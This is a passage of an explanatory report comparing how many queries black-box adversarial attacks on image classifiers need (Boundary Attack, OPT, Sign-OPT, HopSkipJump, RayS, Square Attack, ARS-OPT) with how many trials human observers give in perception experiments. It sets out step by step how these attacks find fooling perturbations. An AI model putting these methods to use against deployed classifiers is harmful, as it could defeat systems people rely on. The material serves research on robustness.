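# Query budgets of black-box attacks on classifiers and trial counts in experiments on human observers

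## The shared setup: learning about a system only from its answers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "banana" or "school bus". Small changes to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier return the wrong name. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. Many methods for finding such changes require access to the classifier's internals. Black-box attacks instead send the classifier one altered picture after another and use only its answers. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how perception depends on physical stimuli, has always worked under a similar limit. Experimenters have no wiring diagram of an observer's visual system, so they show stimuli and record responses.

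A query is one input shown to a classifier, together with the classifier's answer. A trial is one stimulus, or one pair of stimuli, shown to a human observer, together with the observer's response. A computer can send many thousands of queries about a single picture, while one observer usually gives a few hundred to a few thousand responses in a whole study, which this report calls a human-scale budget. Because of this gap, if searches on people have turned up no adversarial examples, people may have none, or the searches may have been too short.

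### Classifiers, perturbations and bounds

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) describe a classifier that works in two steps. A function F turns the picture x into one probability per class, F_c(x), and these add up to 1. The classifier C then returns the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of pictures at which the answer changes from one class to another.

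An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of small changes, one for each number in the picture. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, give the standard definition. Take a picture x that the classifier names correctly as class l. An untargeted attack wants any wrong answer, so it looks for a δ with

C(x + δ) ≠ l and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

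In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t beforehand and needs a δ within the same limit such that C(x + δ) = t. The perturbation bound is the largest change that still counts as small. It consists of the number ε and the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of δ.

Two norms are used most. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. For a picture of three numbers and δ = (0.01, −0.02, 0.02), the l-infinity size is 0.02 and the l2 size is √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03. On a full-sized picture the two norms can rank changes differently, so a value of ε means little without its norm. Shifting all 150,528 numbers by 0.01 gives an l-infinity size of 0.01 and an l2 size of about 3.9. Turning one pixel from black to white gives an l2 size of only 1.73 but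 an l-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the l2 size of this one-pixel change to show how small its perturbations are.

If the bound on a perturbation is large enough, an attack can fool any classifier or person, because, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out, it could replace a picture of a banana with a picture of a crocodile. They use an l-infinity bound of 0.01, which lets each pixel value change by at most one percent of the full range. Within this bound, different perturbations make ResNet-50, a standard classifier, label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no perturbation within the same bound would make a person see a crocodile.

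Whether people can have adversarial examples depends partly on how the term is defined. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes that many applications also require the change to be imperceptible to human observers and to leave their interpretation of the image unchanged. Under that definition, a human adversarial example is a contradiction in terms, which is why Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) reject it in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They define an adversarial example by the mistake it causes, and count an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label that people gave the unaltered picture. They assume that a small perturbation doesn't change what the picture really shows.

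### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can observe, and a margin function h(x) helps to distinguish the cases. For an untargeted attack, h(x) is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the right class. For a targeted attack, it is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability among the other classes. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a banana probabilities of 0.6 for banana, 0.3 for slug and 0.1 for crocodile. The untargeted margin is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the margin for a targeted attack towards crocodile is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. An attack succeeds when it makes h(x) positive while staying within the perturbation bound.

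With full access, called the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's structure and parameters and can use them to calculate the gradient of h. The gradient lists how fast h changes as each number in the picture increases, which gives the attacker a promising direction for changing all 150,528 numbers at once. According to the taxonomy of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), the main reason for studying such a strong assumption is to test a system against the worst case.

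A score-based attack has no access to the classifier's gradient, but it sees the probabilities or scores along with the label. It can therefore compute the margin h(x) for any picture it submits and detect the small change in margin that a small change in the picture produces. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026, hereafter *Gradient Confusion*) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than attacks that see only labels.

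A hard label is an answer that names only the top class. Attacks that use only these answers are called hard-label or decision-based attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent example, assumes the attacker cannot see the classifier's structure, parameters, gradients, confidence scores or training data. The attacker learns only the sign of h. As long as the answer remains "banana", the attacker can't tell a perturbation that has almost reached the decision boundary from one that has made no progress toward it.

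An attacker can also build or borrow a surrogate model that they can fully inspect. They use its gradients to find adversarial examples, then try those examples on the real target. NIST lists such transfer as a separate method, and in some versions the attacker never queries the target while preparing the attack.

Online services limit requests per minute and charge for them, and Chen and colleagues add that a service may treat many near-identical pictures as fraud. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may make on one image before it counts as failed. The 2018 competition between attacks and classifiers described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) set it at 1,000. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors within both the query budget and the perturbation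 bound. If a classifier correctly classifies 80% of images and an attack succeeds on half of those, accuracy under attack drops to 40%. The rate also depends on the target, since adversarially trained models, which their developers trained on attacked images, are harder to fool with small perturbations.

### Trials, psychometric functions and thresholds

In a yes/no task, the observer sees one stimulus and reports whether it contained a target, such as a faint patch of light. Two people with equally good eyes may answer differently because one says yes at the slightest hint and the other waits to be sure. Vision scientists therefore mostly prefer forced choice, in which the observer gets two or more stimuli and has to pick the one that contains the target. A habit of saying yes then no longer helps or hurts.

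Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, used a typical two-alternative version. Observers saw two patterns of moving dots, each for one second with half a second between them, and had to say which moved faster. The slower pattern always moved at 1.5 degrees of visual angle per second. Elsayed and colleagues use the same term, two-alternative forced choice, for a somewhat different task, closer to what a classifier does. Their observers fixed their eyes on a cross and saw a single picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut off further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, for instance cat or dog.

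Either way the experimenter gets one response per trial, and the response is partly a matter of chance. A person who sees no difference at all between two stimuli will still pick the right one half the time. So what the experimenter wants to know is a probability, and the psychometric function gives it: the probability of a given response as a function of stimulus strength. *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research* writes it in a common form as

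ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x),

where x is now the strength of the stimulus and F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that stands for the sensory process (it has nothing to do with the classifier's F above). The guess rate γ is the floor. In a forced choice among m stimuli it is usually 1/m, and in a yes/no task it is the rate of false alarms. The lapse rate λ covers errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as a slip of the finger or a moment of inattention, and keeps the curve from reaching 100%.

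A threshold is the stimulus strength at which the psychometric function reaches a value chosen by convention. Manning and colleagues used 70.7% correct, and many studies use 75%. In a two-alternative task without lapses, the curve reaches 75% where F = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, it peaks at 90% and reaches 75% only where F = 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, so an inattentive observer has a higher measured threshold than an attentive one with identical eyesight.

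*PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, which describes a software toolbox for hearing tests, distinguishes two kinds of threshold. The detection threshold is the weakest stimulus a person can notice on its own, and the discrimination threshold is the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli. To find either one in fewer trials, many experimenters use an adaptive staircase, a rule that sets the strength of the next stimulus based on the observer's earlier responses.

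### One notation for both

Both kinds of search involve a hidden function h. The searcher chooses an input x, the system returns an answer y, and the searcher uses the answers so far to choose the next input. With hard labels, and when only success or failure matters, y is a single bit: 1 if h(x) is above zero and 0 otherwise. The name of the top class can carry more information, up to about 10 bits with 1,000 classes.

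Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, describe a human observer in nearly the same terms. They treat perceived intensity as a black-box function that nobody can read directly and that an experimenter can only probe with answers of 0 or 1:

P(y = 1) = Φ(h(x)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In their forced-choice task, y = 1 means a correct choice. A comparison stimulus that looks exactly like the reference has h = 0 and gives 50% correct, h = 0.67 gives 75%, and h = 2 gives about 98%. Finding a threshold then means finding where h crosses 0.67. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) also treats measuring detection thresholds as a search for the region where a black-box function lies above a given level.

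A classifier fits the formula as a limiting case. Replace h(x) with h(x)/σ, where σ is the amount of noise in the system. As σ shrinks towards zero, the S-shaped curve steepens into a step, and the answer depends only on the sign of h. Repeating a query then gives no new information. The rules of Brendel and colleagues' competition required every classifier to give the same answer to the same input every time and to ignore earlier inputs. Wichmann and Geirhos describe human perception as stochastic and dependent on the sequence of stimuli, and note that it provides no gradients.

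One wrong answer from a person proves very little, because people also lapse or guess when the picture is unaltered. An attacker therefore needs a perturbation that raises the probability of the wrong answer. In a choice between "banana" and "crocodile", let y = 1 stand for "crocodile". For unaltered bananas, h is far below zero, and a targeted attack succeeds if some δ within the bound raises h above zero, making "crocodile" the more likely response. Wichmann and Geirhos say they would be persuaded that their conjecture is wrong if such an attack succeeded in a forced choice between exactly these two names, with the picture in central vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and an l-infinity bound of 0.01.

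This goal differs from measuring a threshold, even though the answers look alike. A person may notice a perturbation easily and still call the picture a banana. The two kinds of study also differ in search dimension, the number of independent directions in which the searcher allows the input to change. Wu and colleagues studied which errors a viewer notices when a headset shows the world through cameras that do not sit where the eyes are. They varied the spacing of the cameras, their distance in front of the eyes, and the delay of the image, so the search dimension was three. An attack that may alter every number in a 224 by 224 colour picture has a search dimension of 150,528, unless the attacker restricts it.

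### The argument under examination

Brendel and colleagues warn that a classifier may seem robust only because the attacks used against it are weak. Elsayed and colleagues note that many attack algorithms rely on a model's architecture and parameters, and that these methods do not seem applicable to people without similar access to the brain. Guo and colleagues, who study neurons in the visual system of monkeys, point out that experimenters who lack detailed knowledge of the system have to try perturbation directions at random. There are so many directions that the experimenters are unlikely to come near the worst one before the experiment ends.

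Put together and stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Finding a small harmful perturbation by search takes more answers than a person gives.
2. A person's answer is worth no more than a classifier's label.
3. Answers from different people cannot be added up.
4. No surrogate model can replace the person.

Therefore the lack of adversarial examples found by searching on people says little about whether they exist.

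The shortage of answers in premise 1 would not be enough by itself, because an experimenter might make up for it in three ways. Each trial might yield more than a label if observers rated their confidence or the experimenter timed their responses. A laboratory could pool answers from a thousand observers. It could also run the whole search on a surrogate model and show people only the finished pictures. Premises 2, 3 and 4 each rule out one of these methods.

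The conclusion is about evidence, so one can accept it and still doubt that human adversarial examples exist. Wichmann and Geirhos think they are exceedingly unlikely, and one of their reasons does not depend on failed searches: people recognise objects largely by shape, which a tiny perturbation cannot change much.

Let s be the probability that the searches so far would have found an adversarial example for people, within a given bound, if any existed. If none exist, the searches are certain to find nothing. If some exist, the searches find nothing with probability 1 − s. By Bayes' rule, finding nothing multiplies the odds that such examples exist by 1 − s. With s = 0.9, even odds fall to 1 to 10, so finding nothing is strong evidence that there are none. With s = 0.02, even odds fall only to 0.98 to 1, so finding nothing is very weak evidence. The four premises are, in effect, reasons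 to think s is close to zero.

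## What attacks spend their queries on

The argument's first premise is that finding a small harmful perturbation by search takes more answers than a person gives. Published query counts for attacks on classifiers range from fewer than a hundred per image to more than a million. Part of that range is due to progress since 2017, and the rest to differences in what the attacker could see, how small the perturbation had to be, and how the researchers counted queries.

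### Three figures for the cost of an attack

Many studies set the query budget at 10,000 per image, and Chen and colleagues set it at 25,000. An attack's success rate cannot fall as the budget grows, so two rates are comparable only at the same budget.

Many papers also report the average number of queries over only the images where the attack succeeded. Leaving out the failures can make a weak attack look efficient. Suppose two attacks run on the same ten images with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the classifier on two easy images, after 300 and 500 queries, and fails on the other eight. Attack B needs 200 and 400 queries for the two easy images and 2,000 for each of the others. B does better on every image, yet A's average is 400 queries and B's is 1,660.

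In *RayS*, Chen and Gu (2020) compared several hard-label attacks on ResNet-50, including OPT and its successor Sign-OPT. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. OPT averaged 1,345 queries per successful attack and Sign-OPT 3,104, but OPT succeeded on only 14.2% of the images and Sign-OPT on 36.0%. These averages leave out the queries spent on failed attacks, each of which used the full budget of 10,000 queries. A fairer figure divides all the queries by the number of successes, which gives about 61,800 for OPT and 20,900 for Sign-OPT.

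Another remedy is to compare attacks only on images where all of them succeed. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) did this for two score-based attacks on Inception v3, another standard classifier. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success and a rival called SimBA averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, Square Attack needed fewer queries than SimBA, averaging 352 against 647.

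An observer who completes 2,000 trials gives 2,000 responses whether or not the search succeeds. The useful figure for comparing attacks with human experiments is therefore the success rate within a number of queries that a person could answer. The average number of queries over successful attacks gives little information about that rate unless the attack almost never fails.

### The Boundary Attack: a random walk with rejection

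An attacker who sees only hard labels has trouble getting started, because every picture close to the original gets the same label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which avoids this problem by starting with a picture that the classifier already labels differently from the original, however little the two resemble each other. The attack then brings the picture closer to the original while keeping the label different.

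1. For an untargeted attack, fill a picture with random pixel values, and draw again if the classifier returns the original class. For a targeted attack, start from a photograph of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which changes the picture but keeps its distance from the original the same. Query the result.
3. If the answer is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again.
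4. If the answer is still wrong, keep the new picture. Otherwise return to the previous one and draw another random step.

Each round uses one or two queries. The attacker also adjusts the step length. Where the decision boundary is nearly flat, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the wrong side of it. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attacker shortens them. The search has converged when the step towards the original has shrunk almost to zero.

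The Boundary Attack converges slowly. On ResNet-50 it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, measured over 20 images. DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were of similar quality, with a median size between those of DeepFool and another white-box attack, by Carlini and Wagner. Brendel and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants an imperceptible change can stop far earlier. In one targeted example, the search moved from a photograph of a Dalmatian towards one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the classifier still labeled the image "Dalmatian".

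Chen and colleagues attribute part of the Boundary Attack's query count to rejected steps. A step that crosses back over the boundary shows the attacker something about where the boundary lies. The attack uses this information to tune the step length but not to choose the next direction.

### OPT: measuring the distance along a ray

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned the problem into one that standard optimisation methods can handle. Draw a ray from the original picture x in some direction θ, and let g(θ) be the distance along it at which the answer first becomes wrong:

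g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which C(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ l.

The label changes abruptly from right to wrong, but g(θ), the distance along the ray to the point where it changes, usually varies smoothly as the ray turns. The attacker can therefore look for the direction in which turning the ray shortens this distance fastest. The best adversarial example lies at the end of the shortest ray.

A binary search finds g(θ) from hard labels alone. Suppose the label is right at distance 8 and wrong at distance 16. The attacker queries the midpoint, 12, and keeps the half in which the label changes. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it from 8 to about 0.008. When the attacker has turned the ray only slightly, they can start the search from the old distance and lengthen or shorten it by 1% at a time until the label flips.

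To decide how to turn the ray, the attacker adds a small random direction u to θ, measures the new distance, and calculates

((g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β) · u,

with β = 0.005. This estimates how the distance changes when the ray turns towards u. A single estimate is very noisy, so OPT averages over 20 random directions. That requires 21 distances. If each takes 20 queries, one estimate costs 420 queries before the attacker has moved at all, and choosing the length of the move costs more.

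The resulting counts were high. Cheng and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures, stopping each untargeted attack at several points.

| Attack | Average queries per image | Average l2 size of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 123,407 | 5.98 |
| Boundary Attack | 260,797 | 3.77 |
| OPT | 71,100 | 6.98 |
| OPT | 127,086 | 4.71 |
| OPT | 237,342 | 3.11 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image at every one of these counts, since there was no perturbation bound and both methods find a misclassified image almost immediately. The extra queries reduced the size of the perturbation, with diminishing returns. The first 56,000 additional queries reduced OPT's average l2 norm from 6.98 to 4.71, and the next 110,000 reduced it only to 3.11. The white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner reached 1.94. A count of a hundred thousand queries is therefore what the methods of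 2018 needed to reach a particular l2 norm, and they would have needed fewer under a looser bound.

### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

OPT spends most of its queries measuring exactly how much nearer or farther the boundary is along each neighbouring ray. In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) realised that the attacker only needs to know whether it is nearer or farther, which takes one query. The attacker already knows the distance g(θ) to the boundary along the current ray, so they query the point at the same distance along the neighbouring ray. If the classifier mislabels that point, the boundary on the new ray is closer. If it labels the point correctly, the boundary is normally farther away.

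The attacker does this for 200 random directions, gives each a sign of −1 (closer) or +1 (farther), and averages the signed directions. The average points roughly towards longer rays, so the attacker turns the ray away from it and runs one binary search to measure the distance along the new ray. Sign-OPT learns less about each direction than OPT does, but it tests 200 directions with 200 queries, whereas OPT would need about 400 queries to test 20.

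In an untargeted attack on ResNet-50 with an l2 bound of 3.0, Sign-OPT succeeded more often than OPT or the Boundary Attack at all three query budgets. It succeeded on 8% of ImageNet pictures within 4,000 queries, 50% within 30,000 and 90% within 160,000, compared with 2%, 14% and 34% for OPT and 0%, 16.6% and 41.6% for the Boundary Attack. Most observers give fewer than 4,000 responses, and within that many queries even Sign-OPT failed on 92% of the pictures.

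### HopSkipJump: where the queries of one iteration go

Chen and colleagues kept the Boundary Attack's starting point but replaced its random steps with steps along an estimate of the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. These steps take the picture deeper into the region of wrong answers. From there, a straight line back towards the original usually meets the boundary closer to the original than before.

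Each iteration starts from a misclassified picture and has three parts. The counts below are for the l2 version and a picture with d = 150,528 numbers.

The attacker uses binary search to find the point on the line between the misclassified picture and the original where the classifier's answer changes. The search stops when the remaining interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) times the line's length. Since log2(d^(3/2)) is about 25.8, this takes 26 queries.

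**Estimating the normal.** In iteration t, the attacker draws B = 100√t random directions u_b, each of length 1. They add a tiny multiple of each to the boundary picture and query the result. Let φ_b be +1 if the answer is wrong and −1 if it is right, and let φ̄ be the average of these values. The estimate is

v = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b.

The estimate v shifts towards probes that land on the wrong side of the boundary and away from the others. Subtracting φ̄ makes the estimate less variable when most of the probes land on the same side, which happens if the picture is slightly off the boundary.

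The attacker first tries a step along v whose length is the current distance from the original divided by √t. If the classifier is correct at the new point, the attacker halves the step and tries again, repeating until the classifier is wrong. With k halvings, this takes k + 1 queries.

| Part of the iteration | Queries at t = 1 | Queries at t = 5 | Queries at t = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 26 | 26 | 26 |
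| Estimating the normal | 100 | 224 | 500 |
| Choosing the step, with one halving | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 128 | 252 | 528 |

By this count, estimating the normal to the decision boundary takes nearly 80% of the queries in the first iteration and about 95% in the twenty-fifth. A budget of 1,000 queries is enough for about five iterations, and 25,000 for about fifty. With a budget on the scale of a human experiment, HopSkipJump can therefore change direction only a few times.

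The binary search has to be so precise because each probe's length is only the current distance divided by d. If the picture is at an l2 distance of 10 from the original, each probe has an l2 length of about 0.00007. If the picture were farther from the boundary than that, every probe would get the same answer and the estimate would be useless. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per number, so the smallest change it can record in a single number is about 0.004, roughly sixty times the length of the whole probe. HopSkipJump with these settings therefore needs a classifier that accepts unrounded numbers and gives exact answers.

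On 100 ImageNet pictures, untargeted HopSkipJump reduced the median l2 distance to 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's median was still 31.95 after 5,000 queries. Targeted attacks were much harder, with medians of 71.99, 38.79 and 10.95 at the same three budgets.

Wichmann and Geirhos proposed testing people with a targeted attack under an l-infinity bound of 0.01. Untargeted HopSkipJump had a median l-infinity perturbation of 0.017 after 5,000 queries and 0.007 after 20,000, so it came within that bound somewhere in between. The targeted version was still at 0.091 after 20,000 queries, about nine times the bound. The proposed test is easier for the attacker in one respect, because the attack only has to make people choose "crocodile" over "banana", whereas on ImageNet it has to make the target class outscore 999 others.

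### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

For l-infinity bounds, Chen and Gu's RayS attack searches for a direction without estimating slopes or normals. Earlier work had found that successful l-infinity attacks mostly change every number in the picture by the full amount allowed, either up or down. RayS therefore considers only directions made of plus and minus signs, one for each number. That still leaves 2^150,528 directions, which RayS searches in blocks.

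The attacker starts with a direction whose signs are all positive and measures the distance to the boundary along it. They then flip the signs of a whole block of numbers at once and run a "fast check", which is a single query along the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. If the classifier still gets the picture right, the attacker drops the new direction. If it gets the picture wrong, the boundary is closer in this direction, and the attacker runs a binary search to measure the new distance. After trying every block, the attacker cuts the blocks in half and goes through them again. Going from one block to 256 blocks takes 511 fast checks, plus a binary search for each improvement.

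RayS, a 2020 attack that sees only the classifier's predicted labels, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of the pictures with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. It used 574 queries on average, with a median of 296. Because the attack failed so rarely, these figures represent nearly all of the pictures.

The bound of 0.05 is looser than those in the earlier l2 studies. Changing each of 150,528 numbers by 0.05 gives an l2 size of 19.4, almost three times that of the perturbations OPT reached after 71,100 queries. So the fall from tens of thousands of queries to a few hundred reflects an easier goal as well as a better method. The proposed test for people uses a bound of 0.01, which is five times tighter.

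RayS's lead over HopSkipJump may also be smaller than it looks, though this does not affect RayS's own success rate. Chen and Gu report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% of the ResNet-50 pictures at this bound within 10,000 queries. In the paper by Chen and colleagues, the median l-infinity size of its perturbations on a 50-layer ResNet was already 0.017 after 5,000 queries, which implies success on more than half of the pictures. The two studies used different pictures, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. RayS also has a narrower use, since it works only for untargeted l-infinity attacks.

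Later attacks use fewer binary searches in other ways. *ADBA* (2024) describes a hard-label attack that compares two directions by testing both at the same distance, an approximate boundary chosen from the middle of the range where boundaries usually lie. If the picture at that distance fools the classifier in only one direction, the attacker knows that the boundary in that direction is closer, without measuring either.

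### What a score adds

Score-based attackers can tell from the score whether a small change helped, even when the label stays the same. They can therefore start from the original picture instead of a misclassified one, and they don't need to stay near the boundary. They can remain within the perturbation bound throughout and stop as soon as the label changes.

Early score-based attacks used the scores to estimate the gradient. ZOO, from 2017, changes one number in the picture at a time and records how the output changes. Estimating the full gradient this way would take at least 150,529 queries for a 224 by 224 colour picture, one for the original and one for each number. ZOO instead adjusts the picture as it goes, one number at a time. NES, from 2018, adds random noise patterns to the whole picture and combines them according to the scores they produce. Andriushchenko and colleagues note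 that such sampling still takes many queries when the picture has many dimensions, and that later attacks therefore searched in fewer dimensions.

SimBA skips the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) starts with a set of directions at right angles to one another, either single pixel values or smooth wave patterns. The attacker picks one and adds a small step along it. If the probability of the right class falls, the step stays. If not, the attacker tries the same step in the opposite direction. A round costs at most two queries. Because the directions are at right angles, the steps cannot cancel each other, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the resulting limit on the perturbation after T steps of length ε:

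‖δ‖₂² ≤ Tε².

After 625 steps of 0.2, for example, the l2 size is at most 5. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the same property also prevents later steps from undoing a poor one.

The Square Attack changes larger areas and can overwrite earlier changes. The l-infinity version first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value up or down by the full bound. The attacker then picks a square at a random position, chooses up or down for each colour channel, and makes one query. The attacker keeps the change if it reduces the lead of the right class over the strongest wrong class. In a 224 by 224 picture, the squares start at about 50 pixels a side and get smaller as the attack goes on.

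The next table shows how query counts fell for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an l-infinity bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Bandits is a successor to NES. SignHunter flips the signs of blocks of pixels, much like RayS, but uses scores to guide the search. The RayS results, included for comparison, come from a separate study with the same bound and budget.

| Attack | Answer used | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
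|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | score | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| SignHunter | score | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | score | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| RayS | hard label | 0.2% | 574 | 296 |

All four attacks almost always succeed, so the averages are fairly safe to compare. RayS needed about eight times as many queries as Square Attack on average, and 27 times as many at the median. That gives a rough idea of how many more queries an attack needs without the scores, although the two attacks differ in other ways too.

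Better use of the scores explains only part of the improvement. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels instead of grouping them in a square, the average rose from 73 to 339 queries, even though the number of changed pixels and the available scores were the same. Their explanation is that convolutional networks, the type of classifier they attacked, first process a picture through filters that each cover a small square patch, so a square change affects more complete patches. The stripes exploit a similar weakness. On one classifier, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures. These savings come from knowing what convolutional networks are sensitive to before making any query. Someone searching for adversarial examples in people would need comparable knowledge of human vision to save as many queries.

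### Ray search with momentum: ARS-OPT

Research on rays has continued, mostly for the l2 norm. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum to Sign-OPT. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps track of two directions: the current ray θ and a second direction m, which accumulates the moves made so far. In each iteration, the attacker

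1. mixes the two into a "lookahead" direction, (1 − α)θ + αm, which anticipates where the search is heading;
2. makes one-query comparisons with neighbouring rays around the lookahead direction, as in Sign-OPT, and combines the signs into a single direction;
3. measures how fast the distance changes along this combined direction, which takes binary searches;
4. updates θ with the result and m with a rescaled version of it.

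Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised form of the method and a smooth, convex distance function, the gap to the shortest ray shrinks in proportion to 1/T² over T iterations. Their corresponding bound for Sign-OPT shrinks as (ln T)/T. The distance to a real classifier's boundary may not be convex, so the proof does not establish how much momentum helps in practice.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and two classifiers: Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer, which is a newer type of network. The table gives the mean l2 size of untargeted perturbations after 2,000 and 10,000 queries.

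| Attack | What the attacker adds | Inception-v4, 2,000 | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | nothing | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | nothing | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | nothing | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT-S | lower search dimension | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| CGBA-H | lower search dimension | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
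| PARS-OPT | two surrogate models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

These figures cannot be compared directly with the HopSkipJump medians above, because they are means over large sets of pictures and a few very large perturbations can raise a mean considerably.

Momentum on its own had mixed results. On Swin, ARS-OPT beat Sign-OPT after both 2,000 and 10,000 queries. On Inception-v4, it was slightly ahead after 2,000 queries and slightly behind after 10,000. Momentum helped more in targeted attacks. After 20,000 queries on Swin, the mean was 6.96 for ARS-OPT and 19.95 for Sign-OPT.

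Reducing the search dimension made a bigger difference to the untargeted attacks. ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions from a space of 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 dimensions, while the full image for Inception-v4 has 268,203. This roughly halved the perturbation at both budgets. But CGBA-H, a 2023 attack that looks for the boundary along a semicircle, did better than ARS-OPT-S on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries, the budget closest to the number of responses a person could give.

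Surrogate models helped most when queries were scarce. PARS-OPT calculates promising directions on models that the attacker can inspect, then uses a few queries to the target to measure how good each one is. On Inception-v4, its mean after 2,000 queries was close to ARS-OPT's after 10,000.

The same pattern appeared with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its perturbation had an l2 size below √(0.001d), about 12.3 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Within 2,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 15.2% of the pictures, ARS-OPT on 16.2%, and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 48.7%. With 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT reached 30.7%, still well below PARS-OPT's result with 2,000.

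## How many answers a human observer gives

At the pace of common laboratory tasks, a person could answer 2,000 queries in one to three hours. Trial counts in published studies of people range from 14 to 4.7 million. Much of that range arises because researchers count different things: trials per threshold estimate, per stimulus, per observer, or across all observers.

### One experiment counted four ways

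Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, measured how small a colour difference people can see. On each trial, three blob-shaped objects appeared for one second, two of the same colour and one slightly different, and the observer picked the odd one out. About half of the trials followed a traditional design. For each observer, the researchers chose 25 reference colours and one direction of change for each colour, then tested 12 sizes of change in that direction, 20 times each.

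Hong and colleagues ran 20 trials per stimulus and 240 per threshold. Seven of the eight observers completed between 12,256 and 12,466 trials, and the eighth completed 12,000. Each observer's data were analysed separately, but together the eight gave about 98,000 answers. The experiment's trial count can therefore be quoted as 240 or about 98,000, depending on whether it is counted per threshold or across all observers.

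A query budget applies to one image, so it is best compared with the number of trials one observer completes on altered versions of one picture. That number is often far below the observer's total. Canas-Bajo and Whitney (2022), in *Individual differences in classification images of Mooney faces*, collected 4,000 trials per person across eight pictures, or 500 per picture. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (2025), each person named 800 objects hidden in visual noise, but every trial showed a new picture, so each person gave only one answer per picture. An experimenter attacking one picture could use all of an observer's trials on it, so the total per observer is the upper limit for a search on one person.

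### Measuring one threshold

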